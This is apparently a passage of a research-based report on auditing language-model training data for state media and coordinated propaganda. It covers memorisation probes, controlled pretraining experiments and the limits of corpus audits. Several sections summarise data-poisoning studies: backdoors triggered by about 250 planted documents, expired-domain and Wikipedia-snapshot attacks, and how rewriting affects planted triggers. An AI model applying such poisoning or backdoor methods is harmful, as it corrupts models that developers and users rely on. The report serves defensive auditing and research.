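Some of these matches are better evidence than others. Several come from Xi's condolence messages, including those after a plane fire in Moscow and an explosion in Beirut. These messages follow a fixed formula, so a model that had seen a few could closely match one it had never seen. GPT-4 correctly gave the new interest rates from a 2015 announcement by China's central bank, but independent newspapers probably reported the same numbers. The most convincing match is from Claude Opus, which exactly reproduced the end of a long passage about training legal officials.

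### DFRLab's probes of Llama

DFRLab ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta. A base model has been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests. It continues whatever text it receives, so it suits this test better than a chatbot that may refuse or paraphrase.

DFRLab first tested the model with a January 2023 RT article containing the false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab entered the opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It also reproduced a press release for a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War, and phone numbers from announcements by public-relations firms linked to Glassbridge. DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from Reliable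 Russian News or from Glassbridge's other pages. The failure with Glassbridge's other pages is unsurprising because the archived pages that DFRLab opened had no article text.

DFRLab attributes the RT result to the many archived copies. That is plausible, because models memorise repeated text more often, but one article is too few to establish it. The model could also have learned the article from copies on other websites. A stronger test would probe hundreds of articles with different numbers of copies in the corpus and compare how often the model had memorised them.

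The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles and before Common Crawl collected many pages from its English-language site. DFRLab therefore could not properly test whether a large model had memorised Pravda text. That test would need a newer base model, and companies seldom release large ones. Chatbots are more widely available, but a chatbot's tuning could stop it from reciting an article it had memorised.

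### What a failed probe does not prove

A text may have been in the training data even if the model fails to reproduce it when probed. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, would reproduce only about 1% of its training data. At that rate, an auditor who tested 100 passages from the training data would have a 37% chance of getting no matches. Anyone who had tried only 300 of the 6,499 three-sentence passages on Claude Sonnet would have had about a 95% chance of missing the only one it could reproduce.

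DFRLab concludes from the failure with Reliable Russian News that a page in Common Crawl does not always reach a model. That is true in general, but this probe can't show whether Meta's filters removed the site's pages or Llama trained on them without memorising any. Llama could easily have memorised less from nearly 10,000 pages, most of which may have appeared only once or twice, than from a single article with 17 copies.

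Refusals can also hide memorised text. The Claude models often refused to complete passages that they classed as sensitive or as possible copyright infringement. Waight and colleagues excluded these refusals from their rates. An auditor who counted them as failures to reproduce the text would underestimate memorisation, especially of politically sensitive text.

A model can also learn a claim without memorising the wording of any article that makes it, especially if a network publishes the claim in many paraphrases. And a successful probe does not show that the model will present the text as true. DFRLab tested only whether Llama could continue the article about the laboratories. An auditor has to test answers to ordinary questions separately.

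Every probe also needs comparison passages that the model could not have seen. The best ones come from the same outlet and cover similar subjects, but were published after the model's training data ends. If a model's output matches 4% of these passages and 5% of the older ones, most of the matches are probably good guesses.

### Training on controlled mixtures

Ideally, a researcher would measure how a set of documents affects a model by training two models from scratch on the same corpus, one with the documents and one without. This costs too much for a large model, so Waight and colleagues continued pretraining an existing one, Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, and on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. The unscripted articles matched the scripted news in subject,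 year and length, and the web pages matched it in length.

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 documents and saved a version after every 6,400. They gave all the versions, and the original model, the same instruction tuning in English. Then they asked 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

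On this scale, 50% means no difference from the original model, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website. The 80% figure therefore means that the new model won about four out of five direct comparisons, not that 80% of its answers praised the government. A win could reflect a small difference in tone. With 144 questions, a 95% interval around 80% runs from about 73% to 86%.

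All three kinds of text, even ordinary web pages, made the answers more favourable. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general, which is why the comparison groups matter. Scripted news had a stronger effect than web pages or unscripted state-controlled news on similar subjects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. Both models trained on news answered no, but the answer after training on unscripted news described a hybrid system, while the answer after training on scripted news described a democratic country.

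The effect also spread to other languages, mostly those whose written forms overlap with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, with some effect in English. The researchers later repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but smaller model, and reached the same conclusions.

The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. Waight and colleagues trained the model on the scripted articles in one block at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence than it does earlier. In a real corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. Llama 2's training data also included so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could make up an unusually large share of the Chinese text it was trained on.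 The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

### Text mixed in from the start

Graf and colleagues avoided the problem of recent text by training small models from scratch on a corpus that included planted text. The planted text favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the chosen company. They used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing.

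The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the chosen company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference should score about 50%. The next table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to a model's score, compared with an otherwise identical model trained without it. The percentages in the headings are the planted text's share of all training tokens.

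| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Text planted at a rate of 0.1% shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model's score by 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples, the shift was only 2.6 points. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs, so a shift that small may be noise. The smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift, whereas the two largest kept less than 15%.

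The simplest reading is that instruction tuning removes most of a planted preference, or at least stops it from affecting the model's answers. If so, an operator who can add content only to the pretraining corpus may have little influence on the finished chatbot. An auditor who tests only the chatbot could also miss a strong effect in the base model, which matters if other developers download and tune that model.

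The format of the planted text made little difference before tuning. Questions and answers without labels, which would be harder for a filter to recognise, shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, but this shift disappeared after tuning.

Graf and colleagues tested no model above 1.3 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The effect could be stronger in them, because larger models memorise more of their training data, and the larger commercial models had larger gaps between their Chinese and English answers. At the lowest rate, the shift in base models also rose with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. However, if the decline in the table continued, a large chatbot would show almost no effect.

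That rise could come from model size, from the amount of planted text, or both, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest. At a rate of 0.001%, the largest model's training data included about 520,000 planted tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest.

The planted text was also far more repetitive than most propaganda. At a rate of 0.1%, the largest model was trained on about 52 million planted tokens. If an example has about 50 tokens, that is roughly a million copies, or 26,000 for each of the 40 examples. Deduplication would remove most of these copies, but it would remove far fewer of the varied articles a network publishes about one dispute. Tuning might also have less effect on a claim about a little-known laboratory than on a preference between two famous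 companies, because a developer is less likely to include the laboratory in the tuning data.

The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. In the Llama 2 experiment, the slant survived instruction tuning, but the model had just read thousands of scripted articles in a row. The most direct test for an auditor would be to remove a real network's pages from a corpus and train a model on the rest, which neither experiment did. A well-funded group could afford a small version, since Graf and colleagues' largest run took about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. The auditor should replace the deleted pages with the same amount of other text and train several models with the network's pages and several without, because models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

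### Separating pretraining from search and later tuning

An auditor can most reliably rule out live search as the source of a claim by running an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. With a commercial chatbot, the auditor has to turn search off and trust that the setting works. To test the setting, the auditor can ask about events after the model's stated training cut-off. If the model describes them accurately, it either has access to newer text or has a later cut-off than its developer states.

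The auditor also needs false claims that the network never published, because a chatbot may agree with almost any claim that a question states confidently. The hypothetical results below show how often a chatbot repeats each kind of claim.

| Setting | Claims from the network | Comparable claims made up by the auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search on | 30% | 6% |
| Search off | 8% | 7% |

With search on, the chatbot repeats the network's claims much more often than the made-up ones, so it is probably finding the network's pages. With search off, the difference is only one percentage point, which is little evidence that the model learned the claims from the corpus. An auditor who tested only the network's claims with search on would have reported a 30% repeat rate and might have blamed the training data.

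Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and any later training on preferred answers, can add a slant as well as remove one. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions. The difference could come from DeepSeek-R1's pretraining corpus, its post-training or Chinese regulation of what the model may say, and comparing finished chatbots can't show which. Hidden instructions can also add a slant without any training. In 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a political topic.

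Asking the base model and the tuned model the same questions helps show which stage of training produced the slant. If both models have it, pretraining is the likelier source. If only the tuned model has it, the flagged documents are probably not the main cause. If only the base model has it, as in most of Graf and colleagues' larger runs, tuning has suppressed it.

This comparison is possible only when the developer releases both versions. For closed models, the auditor can compare answers across languages, but post-training can distort that test too. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the gap between languages by translating questions internally or by extensive tuning. The answers would then agree even if state media still influenced all of them.

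## What a clean audit does not rule out

An auditor who indexes the whole corpus, groups sites by owner and corrects for the detector's errors can still miss harmful text. The methods described so far are meant to detect sources that supply much of the text on a topic, but some attacks need far less text than that, and some hostile text has no suspicious source.

### Attacks that need only a few hundred documents

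*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. Each malicious document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

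The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in total. To test a model, they added the trigger to 300 passages and measured how much this raised the perplexity of its output, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

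The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model took no more malicious documents to compromise than the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German.

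DFRLab's report on propaganda cites the figure of 250 documents, but that figure is for trigger phrases and does not apply to beliefs about a topic. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so a bigger corpus adds no examples of what should normally follow it. In the working share, *n* / (*n* + *m*), *m* is therefore zero and the attacker has 100% of the "topic". With a real dispute, other people write about it too. If a corpus has 2,000 independent documents about a dam, one twice the size will probably have about 4,000, and they compete with whatever a network has published.

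Research on beliefs therefore usually varies the proportion of false text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues training existing models on statements about chosen facts, with the false share set at levels such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Graf and colleagues also measured planted text as a share of training tokens. At their lowest share, the largest model was trained on slightly more planted text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, but its preference between two companies had barely changed after instruction tuning. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and measures, but similar amounts of text clearly did not produce similar degrees of control.

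Proportion also matters for the general damage that corrupted text does to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with and without corrupted text and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*,

where ε is the corrupted share of the training tokens. The constants *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. This experiment used larger shares of corrupted text than backdoor research does, and it did not measure beliefs.

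In the backdoor study, Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents did not have to get past a crawler or filter. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety training. It also considers getting documents into the corpus a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number they need. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

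A topic audit would still be a poor way to find such documents, because they can begin with text on any subject and so need not raise the flagged share of any one topic. Reading a random sample would not help much either, since 30,000 documents drawn from a billion would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 250. Souly and colleagues recommend developing defences for several stages, including tests designed to trigger a backdoor in the finished model.

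### Hostile text on reputable sites

Site-level scores are useful only if a site's owner controls what appears on it. If a newspaper lets anyone comment on an article, the corpus includes the comments as part of the newspaper's page. The page would score as reliable under both TrustRank and expert ratings, and an auditor would probably count it as an independent document.

Text matching can also miss the comment when the page is long. Graf and colleagues' test comments averaged about 37 words, which gives 33 five-word sequences. With a cosine cut-off of 0.2, a page with more than 825 distinct five-word sequences would not match, even if the reference collection contained the exact comment. Splitting pages into sections fixes this, but the auditor still knows only which site hosted the comment, not who wrote it or who directed the writer.

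Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the main text. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that let people comment without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find pages with new user text. These precautions are sensible for news sites, but on a topic that people discuss mainly in forums, removing user comments would also remove most of the independent writing.

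An outsider can also take over or edit a trusted page. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users receive. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind. They bought a few domains to count the downloads but did not serve any altered images.

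Carlini and colleagues' second case was Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, so a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers soon reverse. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, and a median of 8.2% across the other language editions they studied. They made no edits themselves, and expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

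Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the most popular download program can check it. The check also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with snapshots. Carlini and colleagues proposed taking the snapshots in random order or holding them until moderators had reviewed recent edits, but they do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

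"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets, and found none. The attacks were practical in 2023, but the paper is not evidence that they were common.

A text audit should read the copy in the corpus rather than the live page, which may have been corrected or sold since the crawl. But auditors have no trusted original of the web to check Common Crawl against. Carlini and colleagues mention the alternative of accepting content only if it appears on many different sites. A coordinated network can easily meet that condition, so the rule would work only if an auditor first counted sites that depend on each other as one.

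### Corpora that outsiders cannot search

An audit of an open corpus is weak evidence about a commercial model trained on a closed one. The company may run its own crawler, license text from publishers, use different filters or repeat some sources more often than others. A network that supplies 60% of the text on a topic in Common Crawl could supply 5% or 90% in the company's data. Graf and colleagues give a similar warning about their own estimates, which come from a single open pipeline. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX but not the training data of GPT-4o or Claude. For those models they relied on indirect tests such as memorisation probes, which cannot measure how much of the training data on a topic a text made up.

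For a few open models, the developers publish the training data and the software that filtered it. Commercial developers usually name only broad categories of data, such as public web pages and licensed text.

The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content, and companies have until August 2027 to do so for models already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and, for pages they scraped themselves, the top 10% of domains by amount of content.

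An auditor could check such a list for the domains of known networks. But the list would not show how many documents each domain supplied on a topic, so the auditor could not calculate *n* / (*n* + *m*). It also would not show hostile comments on a newspaper's site or copied articles on a machinery company's site. A company could run the same searches internally and publish the counts for each topic without releasing its corpus. Outsiders would have to trust those counts unless an independent auditor could repeat the searches.

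Full disclosure may help attackers, because they can study published filters. Graf and colleagues note that nobody has established how much it helps. In their test, GPT-4.1 revised planted comments over several rounds using feedback from an open pipeline, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. This is modest evidence that openness does less harm than feared, although the test covered only one model and one pipeline.

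### Text that a model has rewritten

When a developer has a language model rewrite web pages before training, the rewriting can keep the claims but remove most of the evidence about their source. Graf and colleagues compared what happened to different kinds of planted text when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents | Survived |
|---|---:|---:|
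| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better | 300 | 65.3% |

The harmful answers in the third row survived rewriting 70.0% of the time, usually without their trigger. Rewriting may therefore protect a model against a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, but do much less against propaganda written in ordinary sentences.

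Paraphrasing also makes propaganda harder to trace, because it can smooth out clumsy translation, correct a misspelled name and drop the line that credits a news agency. Suppose a network has published 60 articles that make the same false claim. If the claim survives at the rate in the table, 39 of the rewritten articles will still contain it, but a search for the original wording might find hardly any of them. The rate for news articles could be quite different, since the test used one model, one prompt and short claims about companies.

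A developer can keep rewritten pages traceable by storing the original web address with each one. This does not work when a model writes new text without a source page, such as a thousand short lessons on European history. If the model has learned a false claim from a coordinated network, it may repeat the claim in those lessons. An auditor who found the claim in the corpus could not trace it to a page, site or publisher.

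### Coordination is not falsehood

Even a perfect list of who wrote every document would not show which claims are true. A ministry might send the same accurate flood warning to fifty local sites, and all fifty copies would be coordinated. True statements can also mislead if someone selects them to support one side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) treats this as a form of attack on systems that look up documents while they answer. For each of 42 controversial topics, it added between two and seven documents that all supported the same side, and it measured their share only among documents that argued for or against. Fact-checking each added document would be a poor defence, because the problem is what the collection leaves out.

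Independent sources can also make the same mistake. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists generally reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes (the correct number is 46). Several laboratories did their own counts and still got 48, partly because they expected to. An audit of that literature would have found many independent sources and no coordination. Dong and colleagues' method for detecting copying might even have flagged the laboratories as copiers, because it assumes that independent mistakes will usually differ. An auditor can report how many independent sources a topic has, but judging whether they are right requires knowledge of the subject.

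The difference between coordination and falsehood also matters for openly state-controlled media. The main argument for treating such text as adversarial is that a chatbot removes the source label, so its readers may not know that Xinhua influenced the answer. Waight and colleagues compare this to covert influence operations, which also separate a message from its source, and argue that the effect does not depend on intent to influence models. A state can fill the web with its own account while censoring its critics. CulturaX contained about 41 times as many documents matching state-coordinated text as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Deleting only the covert copies would leave the same wording in the corpus, in text from official sites.

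One argument against treating state media as adversarial is that these outlets publish under their own names. A model also needs to know what governments say in order to answer questions about them. The category includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as Norway's, and removing it would leave a language such as Uyghur with even less text. Waight and colleagues say that the argument about influence applies to any large institution that makes its text easy to obtain, including companies, interest groups and religious denominations. A rule that classed text as adversarial because its source was large and centrally directed would therefore include a church's published sermons.

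The word "adversarial" is still best kept for publishers who deceive or manipulate, but the argument about influence is a good reason not to count open state outlets as independent of each other or of the same government's covert sites. Suppose a topic has 100 documents of equal length: 50 from a state news agency, 10 from covert portals run by the same government, and one each from 40 independent sites. The adversarial share is 10% if the auditor counts only the covert portals as adversarial, and 60% if the auditor also counts the agency. If the auditor merges everything the government controls into one source, the effective number of sources is 2.7 in both cases.
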